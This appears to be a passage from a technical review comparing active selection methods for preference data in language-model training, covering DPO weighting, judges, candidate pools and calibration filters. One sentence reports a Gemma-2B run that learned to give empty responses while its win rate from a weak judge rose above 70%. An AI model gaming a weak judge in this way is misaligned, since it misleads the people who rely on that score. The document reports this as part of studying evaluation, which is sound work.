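None of this tests epistemic uncertainty. The active rule first selects prompts where the policy's responses have high entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. A prompt such as "suggest a name for my cat" can have high entropy because it has many good answers. The reward difference comes from a single network, so it doesn't measure how much other plausible networks would disagree. The rule uses no dropout, ensemble, epistemic network or Laplace approximation.

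A large difference also indicates confidence. *CoAct* (2026) uses the paper the rule comes from as a baseline and describes it as selecting the pairs whose outcome is least certain. The two papers therefore apply the same idea in opposite directions.

Selecting pairs with large differences in implicit reward may have hindered learning in this setting. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward of the response the judge chose minus that of the other response. A pair with no difference has a weight of 0.5. If one response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the weight is 0.05 when the judge chooses that response and 0.95 when it chooses the other. If the policy's probabilities were accurate, the judge would choose the higher-reward response in about 95% of such pairs, so their average weight would be 0.09, less than a fifth of the weight of a pair with no difference.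 At the start of training, the rule can't rank pairs because the policy and the reference model are identical, which makes every implicit reward zero.

Active selection did seem to help in one situation. When the small model Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a judge called Beaver, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection but didn't fall with active selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points, about what you would expect if one of the three runs had collapsed and the others had been fine. But active selection didn't reliably prevent collapse. On general instructions with DeBERTa, a weaker judge, the actively trained Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average, while the randomly trained one gained 1.1.

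### Judges, candidate pools and training methods

The studies differ in almost every part of the process.

| Study | Judge | Candidates for each prompt | What the labels train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People | Existing pairs | Preference model |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated, with random choices | 100 from a fixed model | Reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated, with random choices | 16 from the current policy | Reward model, which trains the policy |
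| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Language model that scores responses | 30 from 30 models | Policy by DPO, and a separate reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Several from the current policy | Policy by online DPO |

The training method is probably the main reason infomax worked for Asghari and colleagues but not in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. With DPO, the policy trains on the same pairs the judge labels. Asghari and colleagues instead use the judge's labels to train a reward model, which then supplies the signal for training the policy. Only a quarter of the pairs in each policy update are the ones the judge saw. The rest combine a response with a high predicted reward and one with a low predicted reward, much as DeltaUCB does. The judge can therefore label uncertain pairs while the policy still trains on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

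*ActiveUltraFeedback*'s results support this explanation, since InfoMax pairs were about as good as random pairs for training a reward model but much worse for training a policy directly. Training a reward model on the InfoMax pairs and then using it to train the policy would test the explanation directly.

The size of DeltaUCB's advantage also depends on the form of direct training. After training on the full datasets with IPO, an alternative to DPO, DeltaUCB gained 0.126 and random selection gained 0.123. With SimPO, another alternative, the gains were 0.175 and 0.166. Neither gap is larger than the variation between seeds. The InfoMax data did badly with both methods, and with IPO the model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 76% to almost zero. DeltaUCB still reached its best results with far fewer pairs, which matters more to a developer paying for labels.

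The candidate pool matters because a rule can only choose among the responses in it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested DRTS with four pools. The benchmark gain was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with five large and five small models, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest, which was about as poor as InfoMax. A rule that selects for big differences in quality therefore needs a pool that contains them. Responses from a single policy, as in the online DPO experiments, probably vary much less, which may be another reason large reward differences did not help there.

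A varied pool may be a disadvantage for infomax. In a pool of 30 models, the most uncertain responses tend to come from models much weaker than the one being trained. When every response comes from the current policy, the uncertain ones are responses the policy might give, so learning which is better is more likely to be useful.

Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to supply labels and to calculate win rates, so their results show how quickly a policy learns to produce responses that the judge rates highly. This measure can mislead when the judge is weak. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. Asghari and colleagues' judge was far stronger, and their example responses are coherent, but a tenfold saving in labels as measured by win rate may not be tenfold on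 benchmarks like those in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

Noise also differs between the judges. When the judges are human, or simulated with random choices, some comparisons stay close to 50/50 however much the model learns. *AERO* (2026) tries to exclude these comparisons. Before choosing a pair, it discards any whose average entropy across the ensemble heads' predictions is above 0.6 nats, which for a single prediction means a probability between 29% and 71%. It sends prompts on which the ensemble disagrees to an expensive judge and labels the others with the ensemble's average prediction.

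This filter depends on calibration in a way that ranking by variance doesn't. If every head gives a pair a 70% probability, the entropy is 0.61 and the learner discards the pair. Recalibrating with a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability to 84% and lower the entropy to 0.43, so the learner would keep it. The filter can also treat epistemic uncertainty as noise, because the heads may all give 50% to a pair whose responses their shared backbone can't tell apart.

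Few preference-learning studies still measure both calibration and label savings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) measured both on simulated control tasks, and its method matched or beat ensembles and dropout on each. Because calibration and label efficiency improved together, the result can't show whether one caused the other.
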